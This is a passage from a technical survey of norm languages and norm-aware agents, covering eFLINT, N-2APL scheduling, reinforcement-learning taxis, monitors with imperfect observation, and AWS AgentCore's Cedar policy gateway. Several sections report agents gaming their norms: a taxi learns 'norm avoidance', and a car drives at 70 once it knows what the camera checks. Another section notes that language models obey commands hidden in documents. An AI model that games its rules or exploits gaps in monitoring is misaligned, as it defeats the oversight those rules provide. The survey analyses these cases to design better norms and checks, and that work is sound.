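eFLINT's developers say plainly that it suits software experts and not lawyers. Computer science students find it fairly easy to learn, but a legal expert would have to think about synchronised actions and the enumeration of types. Some of the pitfalls would surprise programmers too. If a program defines "number" as 1 to 5 and records only 1, 3 and 5, a simple count returns 5. If it defines "number" as any integer, the same count returns 3, because the interpreter cannot list infinitely many integers and considers only the recorded ones.

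Neither interpreter can report which sequence of rules made a fact true, although the reference interpreter keeps a history of the steps. This limits one of the main benefits of a separate norm program, the ability to explain a decision to the person it affects.

eFLINT also has no general way to give one norm priority over another, for instance because a statute outranks a company policy. In the banking study, fulfilling a duty under one policy could violate another. The developers are considering a redesign with a small core language for computers and separate languages on top for legal experts.

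### Symboleo for contracts, Catala for taxes

Like eFLINT, Symboleo is based on Hohfeld's work, but it covers only contracts, so the language has the possible states of a contract built in. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) describes a Symboleo program as a template with parameters, such as the parties, quantities and deadlines, along with the obligations and powers that depend on them. People have used it for supply-chain contracts, according to *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025).

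Catala is a language for laws that prescribe calculations, such as taxes and benefits, and has no built-in concepts of obligation, permission or power. According to *Catala* (2021), each paragraph of the statute has a matching piece of code, and the language's logic directly handles general rules with exceptions. Lawyers can therefore check the code against the text beside it, a feature eFLINT does not yet offer. The French public finance administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

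## Agents that weigh norms when they plan

An eFLINT reasoner can notify a bidder's agent that it owes 180 for a watch, but the agent's own code determines how it responds. An agent that cannot represent duties will carry on as before, and if it is later fined, it will detect the change in its bank balance but not the reason for it. A norm-aware agent can weigh the payment, the deadline and the penalty against its other plans before deciding whether to pay.

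### Rules outside the agent and inside it

Dybalova and colleagues use a speed limit to illustrate the difference between regulating agents from inside and from outside. A manufacturer can program its cars not to exceed the limit, or the road authority can install cameras that identify speeding cars. The manufacturer's method gives the authority no remedy when a car speeds anyway. The cameras work on any car, but a car whose program has no concept of a limit cannot take the cameras into account when it chooses its speed.

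A norm-aware agent, such as the car's program, receives the rule and its penalty as data. The authority keeps both outside the car, where it can change them. Many designs then make the agent obey. The survey by Yan and colleagues describes an architecture called NoA, whose agents filter out every action that violates a norm they have adopted, and another design that removes plans with forbidden actions from the agent's library. This is regimentation inside the agent, which therefore cannot weigh whether to comply.

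### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most norm-aware agents follow the BDI model, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the states it wants to bring about (usually called goals), and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The programmer writes the plans in advance, along with rules for choosing among them. Here is one such rule, from a program by Dybalova and colleagues:

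```
at(X,Y) <- true | { moveTo(X,Y); } : 60000
```

An agent whose goal is to be at position (X,Y) can adopt a plan to move there, which takes 60,000 milliseconds. The word "true" means that the rule applies whatever the agent believes.

The rule is written in N-2APL, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan developed from the BDI language 2APL in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (2012). They added the time at the end of the rule because an agent cannot tell whether it will meet a deadline without knowing how long its plans take.

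### How norms enter the agent's deliberation

Alechina and colleagues use the example of an agent that reviews papers for a conference. The conference's norm interpreter sends it an obligation to finish a review by a deadline, with blacklisting as the penalty for missing it. The agent adds the review to its goals. The review has no value to the agent in itself, so the agent gives this goal the same priority as staying off the blacklist.

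The agent stores a prohibition rather than turning it into a goal, and compares it with the effects of each plan. If those effects include the forbidden state, the agent weighs the sanction against the plan's purpose.

The designer ranks all goals and sanctions in a single order. An agent is called social if its obligations all rank above its own goals, and selfish if they all rank below. The ranking shows which item matters more but not by how much. Missing a deadline for a major conference may be worse than missing one for a workshop, but the ranking can't express whether it is as bad as missing two workshop deadlines. For the agent, one higher-ranked item always outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones.

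To build a schedule, the agent goes through its possible plans from highest priority to lowest. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition ranked above the plan's purpose. Some plans, such as taking a train, can run alongside others and only have to finish by their own deadlines. Plans that need the agent's full attention, such as reviewing a paper, have to run one at a time. The agent orders these by deadline and adds a new one only if every plan in the schedule would still finish on time.

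### A van that pays two fines

Suppose an agent controls a delivery van that can do only one job at a time. Delivering medicine earns 100, and collecting a parcel earns 10. The city requires the van to attend an inspection or pay a fine of 50. It also prohibits vans from using a bus lane that is on the route for both jobs, and the fine for using it is 20. The designer has ranked the jobs and the rules by the amount of money involved.

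| Rank | Goal or sanction | Time needed | Deadline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver the medicine (earns 100) | 40 minutes | In 60 minutes | Scheduled, despite the bus lane |
| 2 | Avoid the inspection fine (50) | 30 minutes | In 50 minutes | Dropped, because it doesn't fit with the delivery |
| 3 | Avoid the bus-lane fine (20) | None | None | Outranked by the medicine, but not by the parcel |
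| 4 | Collect the parcel (earns 10) | 15 minutes | In 60 minutes | Dropped, because of the bus lane |

If the van went to the inspection first, the medicine would arrive after 70 minutes, which is 10 minutes late. The agent therefore delivers the medicine, pays 70 in fines and makes a net gain of 30. Obeying both norms would have earned nothing. The agent then skips the inspection, because it would have to pay that fine even if it went late.

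Suppose the medicine earns only 60. The ranking is the same, so the agent makes the same decision and loses 10. It compares 60 with 50 and with 20 separately, but never with their sum, 70. Repeated violations cause a similar problem. The city would charge the van each time it entered the bus lane, but the agent checks only whether the plan has the forbidden effect. It therefore treats a route that enters the lane five times as no worse than one that enters it once.

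### In what sense the choice is rational

Alechina and colleagues use a ranking because adding up values would make deliberation too slow. They call an agent "perfectly norm-aware rational" if it commits to the best set of plans it can complete on time, for example the set with the highest total value. Finding this set is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits in a bag of limited size. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case.

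They therefore prove a weaker property for N-2APL agents. The agent commits to a "preference-maximal" set of plans, leaving out a plan only if the plan cannot finish on time, clashes with plans of equal or higher priority, or breaks a prohibition of equal or higher priority. The time needed to find such a set grows only with the square of the number of plans.

A preference-maximal set isn't always the best one. Suppose plans A, B and C have equal priority, and A conflicts with both B and C, which are compatible with each other. Committing to B and C would be better, but A alone is also preference-maximal, and the agent will commit to it if it considers A first.

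The definition also does not require the plans in the set to obey any prohibition. It only restricts the reasons for leaving plans out, so, read literally, it would accept a set with a plan that breaks the most serious prohibition. The scheduling algorithm is stricter, because it checks every plan against the prohibitions before adding it.

The proof also depends on restrictions in the language. Prohibitions cannot have deadlines, because scheduling around them would again be intractable. An N-2APL agent therefore cannot plan to wait until a bus-lane ban ends at 7 p.m. The agent must also know in advance how long each plan will take. If the medicine delivery took 65 minutes instead of 40, the van would miss both deadlines even though its choice was rational by this definition.

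### Joining the agent to an interpreter

In 2013, Dybalova and colleagues presented what they believed was the first implementation of N-2APL, connected to the 2OPL interpreter. The agents and the interpreter read and write facts in a shared store called a tuple space instead of sending each other messages. The tuple space notifies them of new facts that concern them.

The developers tested the connection with the GeoSense game, in which pursuers search an area such as a park for a virtual truck carrying radioactive waste. A coordinator can place a virtual coin on the map to send a pursuer to a particular spot, and the following then happens:

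1. The coin's position enters the store as a fact.
2. The interpreter finds that a norm applies and writes an obligation into the store. The pursuer must take a radiation reading at the coin within 15 seconds or lose 300 points.
3. The store notifies the pursuer's agent, which adds the reading to its goals and works out a new schedule.
4. If the store contains no such reading by the deadline, the interpreter deducts the points.

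A separate process writes the current time into the store every second, so the agent and the interpreter use the same clock.

The truck's program shows how an agent can accept a sanction. In this program, a lower number means a higher priority. Reaching position (2,2) has priority 3, avoiding the loss of 500 points has priority 4, and dropping some of the waste has priority 5. The truck will therefore enter a forbidden area if that is the only way to reach (2,2), but not to drop waste. The program ranks only the loss of exactly 500 points, so if the organisers changed the penalty to 600, the truck's designer would have to add a new entry.

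People normally play GeoSense in teams, and the developers hoped that people and software agents would eventually play together under the same norms. The version they describe has only software agents. It shows that the connection works, but they do not report how well the agents played.

### Planning with values instead of ranks

The van's agent lost 10 because it could not add two fines together. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give each goal a value and each norm a cost, and compare plans by their totals:

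```
utility of a plan = values of the goals it achieves
                    - costs of the norms it violates
```

Their planner also composes its own plans from individual actions, whereas an N-2APL agent chooses from plans that a programmer has written.

In their example, an agent makes plans for a team responding to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, at a cost of 5. Another requires the team to stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it, at a cost of 10. The planner found three plans:

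| Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | Building a shelter too soon, counted twice | 25 + 18 - 5 - 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 43 |

The second plan has two violations because the agent detected shocks twice, and each detection started its own ban. The best plan breaks no norms, so the example does not show the agent choosing a violation. But if that plan were unavailable, the agent would prefer the second plan to the compliant plan worth 25.

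Two of the definitions have odd consequences. A goal counts as achieved if its conditions hold at any moment during the plan, so the team could supply the hospital with water for a single time unit, then cut it off, and the plan would still earn the full 25. A sequence of actions that achieves no goal doesn't count as a plan, so the van's agent could never choose just to attend the inspection, even if every alternative lost money.

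Shams and colleagues implemented the planner in answer set programming, the technique behind InstAL, and proved that it finds every valid plan and no invalid ones. They call the planner a proof of concept. It cannot yet replan when something interrupts the current plan, and interruptions would be common after an earthquake.

### Agents that decide on sanctions

Agents can also weigh sanctions when deciding whether to impose them on others. Yan and colleagues separated sanctions from norms in NPL partly so that agents could choose a response to suit the circumstances. Their agents keep one store of norms and sanction rules and another of past sanctions and their effects. An agent can detect violations, decide on sanctions and carry them out, and a designer can give different agents different combinations of these abilities.

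They implemented the design for myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows, and a unit agent checks whether each bottle contains the right amount. If the fill level is wrong and the valve agent's record has become poor enough, the unit agent orders the valve agent to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the unit agent orders the valve to clean itself, since residue may be blocking it. After five, the plant agent can stop sending orders to that unit or call for a manual repair.

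These sanctions correct faults and do not need to deter anyone. Yan and colleagues assume that agents carry out the sanctions they receive, so the valve agent cannot decide that a violation is worth the consequences. The case study also leaves out the underlying model's abilities to check whether sanctions work and to revise them. The team has not yet measured whether the sanctions make filling more accurate, and plans to test the system on the real plant.

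### Learning to avoid violations

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total. A designer could discourage violations by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against this. If rewards have no upper limit, the agent may find one large enough to outweigh the penalty.

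Alcaraz's agent instead learns two separate estimates for each action, the reward it will lead to and the number of violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and then chooses the one with the highest reward among them. In one example, an autonomous taxi in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h has to pick up a customer near a parking spot:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
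|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. During training, a component called the judge determines what counts as a violation by combining arguments from several stakeholders. The taxi company's arguments include an exception that lets taxis stop on the road, but the police's arguments cancel it when there is a parking spot nearby.

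The trained agent no longer needs the judge, so the stakeholders can keep their arguments private. However, the agent cannot follow a norm it was not trained on, whereas an N-2APL agent can receive a new obligation at any time and look for a plan to fulfil it.

Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, with 2 million training steps per experiment. In the basic version, the agent broke no norms and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It lost the two points because it could not tell exactly when the morning, during which the taxi is off duty, would end. In a version where the taxi lost no points for waiting before it picked up a passenger, the agent got the best possible score, 140.5, again without breaking any norms.

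However, the taxi unexpectedly achieved this score by learning to wait until evening before picking up its passenger. It could then drive fast, because speeding was allowed in the evening if the taxi was running late with a passenger. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to limit it in a later chapter of the thesis.

Putting violations first also makes the agent very cautious, because it will give up any amount of reward to avoid even a small risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore tested a variant with a margin of tolerance. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took a shortcut across a pavement and collected more reward than the strict agent, which kept to the road.

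### When a norm depends on what the agent believes

An agent can only weigh the norms that it knows apply. Suppose a self-driving car detects an emergency vehicle behind it and has to move right to let it pass, but must not move right if a cyclist is there. The car's sensors cannot determine whether one is. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses this case to introduce a logic in which norms can depend on beliefs ("doxastic" means "relating to belief").

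The duty to move has a weight of 1, and the prohibition has a weight of 2. The car assumes the worst case, so it stays put, because staying carries a penalty of 1 and moving right could carry a penalty of 2. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong decision, because moving right would have violated nothing. An agent that used probabilities might decide differently. If it put the chance of a cyclist at one in ten, moving right would have an expected penalty of only 0.2.

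The logic also distinguishes between two versions of the prohibition:

```
F(r | B c)    moving right is forbidden if the car believes there is a cyclist
F(r | B̂ c)    moving right is forbidden if the car cannot rule out a cyclist
```

The car has no belief about the cyclist either way, so only the second version forbids it from moving. The first version would be a poor rule because a car with worse sensors would have fewer restrictions.

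Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite both norms in terms of belief. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Staying put now violates neither norm, whether or not there is a cyclist. They prove that if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs contain no errors, the best decision from the agent's point of view is also the best given the actual facts. The beliefs can be incomplete, as the car's are.

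This solution suits norms that a designer builds into an agent. An outside interpreter would find a belief as hard to check as an intention to dodge the fare. It can observe that the car stayed put, but not whether the car had ruled out a cyclist.

### Fines as prices

One objection to norm-aware agents is that they violate norms by calculation. The van enters the bus lane because 20 is small compared with 100. An agent that can weigh sanctions can work out which ones are too small to deter it.

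If agents weigh sanctions when they plan, the people who set a sanction can make it large enough that compliance is the better option. The sanction has to be larger when violations often go undetected. Yan and colleagues' survey describes a model by Fagundes and colleagues in which agents consider both the penalty for a violation and the probability of being caught. Suppose a train ticket costs 4 euros, the fine for travelling without one is 10 euros, and inspectors catch one fare dodger in five. Dodging the fare then costs 2 euros on average, so an agent that minimizes its expected cost will not buy a ticket. The operator can change that decision by raising the fine above 20 euros or by catching more than two fare dodgers in five.

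A well-chosen fine also avoids the problem with the station gate, which would stop a rescuer as well as a fare dodger. The bus-lane fine of 20 deters vans on minor errands but not the van delivering medicine, and the city doesn't need to know what any van is carrying.

But in an open system, the people who set the fine may not know what an agent stands to gain or how it makes comparisons. Every increase in the fine matters to an agent that adds up costs. With the van's agent, however, raising the bus-lane fine from 20 to 90 would not affect the medicine delivery, while a fine of 101 would stop it.

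Some norms should hold no matter how much reward an agent could gain by violating them. In the earthquake example, the planner would let the team keep distributing poisoned water if this gained more than 10 points elsewhere. For these norms, a designer can put compliance ahead of every reward, as Alcaraz does, or block the action with a gate. Even then, an agent can look for ways around a norm without breaking it. A higher fine for speeding would not have stopped the taxi from waiting until evening, because waiting was not a violation.

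## Checking norm programs and monitoring with incomplete information

The taxi that waited until evening to speed broke no norm, so a norm interpreter would not have flagged it. If the waiting was a problem, the fault was in the norms. Designers can look for such faults by checking the norm program before the system goes live.

### Faults in a program that runs

A norm program can run without errors and still demand the impossible. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example with a robot that cares for a person at home. Its rules are in SLEEC, a language close to English that takes its name from the five kinds of norm in the paper's title. Rule R2 deals with smoke:

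```
when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

Rule R3, which covers falls, requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of finding the person on the floor. The rule makes an exception to respect the person's wishes, so the robot must not call during those four minutes unless the person assents.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires the robot to call by minute 3, but R3 forbids it to call before minute 4. The rules clash only when the two events happen close together, so the conflict is easy to miss. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first. But if the alarm comes first, and the person falls and refuses help 90 seconds later, before the robot has called, the ban would last past R2's deadline.

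R3 is also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling for help when the person may need it most.

A gap is the opposite fault, in which agents obey every rule and the harm still happens. In their 2013 survey, Alechina and colleagues give the example of a traffic code whose speed limit does not apply to motorcycles. A tool can find a gap only if the designer first describes the harm, because the harm does not appear in the rules.

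Some duties are impossible for the agent that holds them to fulfil. An agent might be responsible for keeping a flat at 18 degrees but have no permission to change the heating. A duty can also become impossible while the system is running. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient's consent changes during monitoring, one rule forbids the system to continue, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller cannot satisfy both.

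Finally, a sanction may fail to restore an acceptable state. After the fine in the station program, the passenger is still on the platform without a ticket, so the violation continues. Adding a ticket to the sanction would not help in the 2008 language, because a sanction that contradicts a recorded fact blocks the action that triggered it.

### Why consistency is not enough

A set of rules is logically consistent if some course of events satisfies all of them. Alechina and colleagues show with a traffic example why this is too weak a test. One norm forbids drivers to cross a red light. Another also forbids it, but says that paying a fine repairs the breach. As plain statements about what happens, they look like this:

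```
ban:               ¬cross         nobody crosses
ban with repair:   cross → pay    anyone who crosses pays
```

Both statements are true if nobody crosses, so the rules are consistent. The first also implies the second, so a logical check might lead the designer to delete the second as redundant.

But suppose a driver crosses and pays. Under the second norm, paying settles the matter, but under the first the violation stands. An interpreter that suspends licences after three violations would have to determine whether this one counts. Alechina and colleagues leave open whether this is a conflict, and the answer depends on whether the legislator meant the fine to settle the matter or only to punish. The consistency check does not detect this difference, because the norms agree on what drivers should do and differ only on what follows if they don't.

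A conflict can also arise from the repair required after a violation. If one rule requires late payers to pay a surcharge and another forbids surcharges, the conflict appears only once somebody pays late. Permissions cause a similar problem. When one rule permits an action and another forbids it, an agent can satisfy both by never performing the action. The rules are therefore consistent, but an agent that relies on the permission still gets punished.

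### Proving that the gate works

To prove properties of programs in their 2008 language, Dastani and colleagues extended propositional dynamic logic, a standard logic for reasoning about programs. It has two main operators:

```
[α]φ     φ holds after every possible way of performing α
⟨α⟩φ     there is a way of performing α after which φ holds
```

Here α can be a single action or a combination, such as "enter; embark" for one action followed by another. The operators express two kinds of property. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good can happen. These are examples for the station, with a minus sign for "not" and the fine named as in the program:

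```
safety:    -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket  →  [enter; embark] ⊥
liveness:  -at_platform ∧ -in_train  →
           ⟨if -ticket then buy_ticket; enter⟩ (at_platform ∧ -fined10)
```

⊥ stands for a contradiction, which no state can contain, so "[enter; embark] ⊥" means that the two actions cannot be performed in sequence. The safety property therefore means that a passenger without a ticket cannot enter the platform and then board. The liveness property is that a passenger can reach the platform without a fine by buying a ticket first if they have none. This holds only if the passenger has no earlier fine, because no action in the program removes one.

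The proof of the safety property uses three axioms. Under the frame axiom, an action brings about its postcondition and leaves other facts unchanged. The counts-as axiom turns each counts-as rule into an implication, and under the regimentation axiom, viol⊥ implies a contradiction.

```
1. -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
      → [enter] (at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket)       frame axiom
2. at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
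      → [embark] (-at_platform ∧ in_train ∧ -ticket)      frame axiom
3. in_train ∧ -ticket → viol⊥                             counts-as axiom
4. in_train ∧ -ticket → ⊥                                 3 and regimentation axiom
5. -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
      → [enter][embark] ⊥                                 1, 2 and 4
6. -at_platform ∧ -in_train ∧ -ticket
      → [enter; embark] ⊥                                 5, rewritten as a sequence
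```

Entering leaves the passenger on the platform without a ticket (line 1). Boarding from there would put them on the train without a ticket (line 2). That state is a contradiction (line 4), so the passenger cannot board.

This result conflicts with another published axiom, under which an agent can perform an action whenever the action's precondition holds. The precondition for boarding does not require a ticket, so the axiom implies that the passenger can board without one. The safety proof does not use this axiom, but a liveness proof needs something like it to show that an action is possible. The axiom should therefore exempt actions that the gate blocks.

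With several agents, a property has to hold for every order in which their actions can occur. If two agents perform ten actions each, there are 184,756 possible orders, too many to examine by hand.

### Checking the station by machine

Aştefănoaei and colleagues automated the checks with Maude, a language whose programs are rules for rewriting one expression into another. They wrote the interpreter's transition rule as a single rewrite rule, so they could run the formal definition of the norm language directly. Maude includes a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and returns a counterexample if a property fails.

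They tested a passenger who plans to enter and board without buying a ticket, and checked two properties. Here □ again means "always" and ♦ means "eventually":

```
regimentation:   □(in_train → ticket)
enforcement:     at_platform ∧ ¬ticket → ♦ fined
```

With the gate rule off, the model checker found that regimentation failed and showed the passenger boarding without a ticket. Turning the rule on made the property hold, but the system stalled because boarding was the only step left in the passenger's plan. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property of this kind, so designers need to check liveness as well.

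The model checker also confirmed enforcement, but only for the initial state, because the formula has no □ in front. The passenger is not yet on the platform in that state, so the formula would be true even for a program without fines. With □ added, the formula would cover every state, and the station program would still satisfy it because the fine is imposed in the same step as the violation.

These checks apply to one passenger with a known plan. In an open system the designer does not know the agents' plans and would have to model a passenger who may attempt any action at any time.

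### Borrowed model checkers and built-in obligations

Many verification tools reuse model checkers that engineers developed for ordinary software. The language FL, which Alechina and colleagues describe in their survey, expresses norms in linear temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". Existing model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV, which have been optimised for decades, can therefore check these norms. But FL has no basic operator for obligation, so a designer has to encode by hand the difference between a ban and a ban whose violation can be repaired. Parvizimosaed et al. apply a similar approach to contracts written in the language Symboleo, with a tool that can check, for example, whether a contract terminates.

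The contract language CL has such operators, and each obligation or prohibition can carry its own repair. The two traffic norms would look like this:

```
F_⊥(cross)         crossing is forbidden, and nothing repairs it
F_O(pay)(cross)    crossing is forbidden, and anyone who crosses must pay
```

CLAN, a tool that Fenech, Pace and Schneider, in *CLAN*, present for this language, builds a map of the states a contract can be in. It labels each state with the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in force, and then looks for four kinds of conflict:

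- an obligation and a prohibition on the same action
- a permission and a prohibition on the same action
- obligations to perform two mutually exclusive actions
- a permission for one action and an obligation to perform another that excludes it.

Fenech and colleagues tested CLAN on a contract between an airline and its ground crew. One clause says that once the check-in desk has opened, the crew must issue a boarding pass to any customer whose documents and luggage are in order. Another forbids the crew to issue boarding passes after the desk has closed. CLAN found that when a customer arrives late with the right documents, the crew is both required and forbidden to issue a pass. Ending the duty when the desk closes resolves the conflict.

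However, CLAN would not report a conflict between the two traffic norms, because none of its four kinds of conflict covers two prohibitions with different repairs. Some simple rules are also hard to write in CL. Alechina and colleagues note that CL can easily express the rule that a borrowed book must eventually be returned, but that the rule becomes complicated when somebody borrows several books.

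SLEEC has both pairwise and global checking tools. One uses the FDR model checker to compare rules two at a time, so it would miss a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined. Suppose the care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of an alarm, must phone the person's daughter before any such call, and must not phone the daughter at night. It can obey any two of these rules, but not all three when the alarm goes off at night.

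The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, considers all the rules together by translating each check into a test of whether a set of logical formulas has a solution. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves that this translation is exact for two faults. A rule can never apply without some rule being violated if and only if no history both triggers it and obeys every rule. A rule is redundant if and only if no history breaks it while obeying all the others. By this definition, the ban with a repair is redundant given the plain ban, so the red-light problem remains.

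### How large a program the tools can check

The largest contract that Fenech and colleagues report produced 64,000 states. CLAN took around 94 minutes and 700 megabytes of memory to analyse it. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, because CLAN has to consider every combination that could happen at once. Ten actions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

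*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules. The tool's first version found 40 problems in them, about one for every six rules. This suggests faults are common even in rules that experts write carefully. But each system in such studies has far fewer rules than a national traffic code, and Alechina and colleagues wrote in 2013 that researchers had tested the tools in their survey only on small cases.

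Checking whether agents can achieve a required outcome is even harder when they see only part of the situation. According to Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, the difficulty ranges from NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, to undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. They propose checks that need less computation and give a lower and an upper bound on the answer. If the lower bound is "yes", the designer does not need the exact calculation.

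### Monitors that cannot see everything

All these checks assume that the interpreter can detect when an agent breaks a norm. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) drop this assumption. They define a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. Two histories look the same to the monitor if its answers are the same at every step. The monitor reports a violation if every history that fits its observations breaks the norm, and reports compliance if none does. Otherwise it reports "undefined".

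In one example, a car may drive at no more than 60 mph between two points on a ring road. The possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. A car going 80 has certainly broken the limit, but at 60 or 70 it is undefined whether the car has broken it, because the camera cannot distinguish between those two speeds.

The road authority could buy a better camera. If that is too expensive, it can replace the norm with one that the existing camera can check. Alechina and colleagues show how to construct the replacement from two approximations of each condition in the norm. The inner approximation, marked ⁻, holds only when the monitor can be sure that the condition holds. The outer approximation, marked ⁺, holds whenever the monitor cannot rule the condition out. With c for the activation condition, φ for the content and d for the deadline,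 the replacements are:

```
obligation     (c, O(φ), d)   becomes   (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
prohibition    (c, P(φ), d)   becomes   (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)
```

The monitor resolves every doubt in the agent's favour. An obligation begins only when the monitor can establish that it applies, counts as fulfilled if the agent might have fulfilled it, and expires only when the deadline has certainly passed. A prohibition ends as soon as its deadline might have arrived, and the monitor counts a breach only if it is certain.

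For the camera, the ban on exceeding 60 becomes a ban on exceeding 70:

| Speed | Original norm | Monitor's answer on the original norm | Replacement norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Obeyed | Undefined | No violation |
| 70 | Violated | Undefined | No violation, so the monitor misses it |
| 80 | Violated | Violation | Violation |

Alechina and colleagues prove that this method misses some violations but never reports a false one. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that any other replacement that the monitor can check and that never produces a false report misses at least as many violations. The monitor may report some violations late because it waits until it can determine that a deadline has passed.

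An authority that cared more about catching every offender could reverse the approximations. With this camera, it would have to report every car, since any car might be doing more than 60. That might be acceptable if a report only led a person to check the case, but not if it led to an automatic fine.

The guarantee against false reports depends on the designer's assumptions about how observations relate to the norm. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is adequate, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text. It will miss a violation by a lecturer who sends a grade and enough filler to reach the minimum. If good feedback can be shorter than the minimum, the software will report a lecturer who did nothing wrong.

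Finding the best replacement can take exponential time, because a monitor with 20 questions can distinguish up to about a million kinds of state. Alechina and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard, so no method is likely to avoid this. But the designer has to solve it only once. Monitoring then takes little computation, because for each norm in force the monitor needs only the current state and a record that the norm has come into force.

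According to Alechina and colleagues, norm-aware agents should learn which norm the monitor really checks, because they cannot otherwise rationally choose whether to comply. This has both benefits and drawbacks for the road authority. A car that weighs only fines would drive at 70 once it knew about the camera.

Agents can also supply information that a central monitor lacks. Alcaraz cites work by Alechina and others in which agents have incentives to monitor one another and detect all or nearly all violations at no cost to the system. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model judges reports against agents. It receives the norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report, and answers 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if it is uncertain. The 0.5 is similar to the formal monitor's "undefined", which is given only when the observations fit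 both a history with a violation and one without. The language model judges its own uncertainty, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that the agent broke a norm.

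## Executable policies for language-model agents

A language model that judges reports about other agents can make the same kinds of mistakes as those agents, so companies that deploy language-model agents also use fixed rules. A component between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the rules and either runs it or refuses it. The component is a norm interpreter, and the rules, which developers usually call policies, form a norm program.

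### A refund limit at the gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers such a component in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, and a policy engine evaluates each one before the gateway passes it on. AWS presented a preview in December 2025 and announced the full release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

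AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the language model as untrusted, because nobody can predict its output with certainty and it does not reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from commands hidden in a document it reads. But the model can affect the outside world only through the software that runs its tools, so a check there works whatever the model outputs, though only for tool calls that go through AgentCore's gateway.

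Developers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for deciding who may do what. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* gives this rule for refunds, here with comments added:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,                  // a logged-in user
  action ==
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",  // the tool
  resource ==
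    AgentCore::Gateway::"<GATEWAY_ARN>"               // the gateway
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&       // the user's role
  context.input.amount < 200                          // dollars in the call
};
```

If this is the only rule, the engine decides four sample calls as follows:

| User's role | Refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | $150 | Allowed |
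| refund-agent | $200 | Refused, because 200 is not less than 200 |
| sales | $150 | Refused |
| None | $150 | Refused |

The engine refuses the last three calls because no rule permits them, even though no rule forbids them. The second row shows how easily a limit can shift by one dollar when someone turns it into code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for amounts below 500 and so refuses a refund of exactly $500.

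The rule takes the role from a token that the login system issued, so the model cannot make it up. It takes the amount from the tool call, which the model wrote. That is harmless here, because the tool pays out whatever amount the call contains. It matters more in another of AWS's rules, which forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. That rule takes the order date from the call, so if the model gets the date wrong, the engine applies the rule to the wrong date.

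The gate is a clear case of regimentation, but AgentCore also has a log-only mode, which AWS suggests for testing rules. In this mode, the engine records its decisions but lets every call through, which amounts to detecting violations without punishing them.

### One permit is enough

Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. The engine decides each call in three steps:

1. If any forbid rule matches, it refuses the call.
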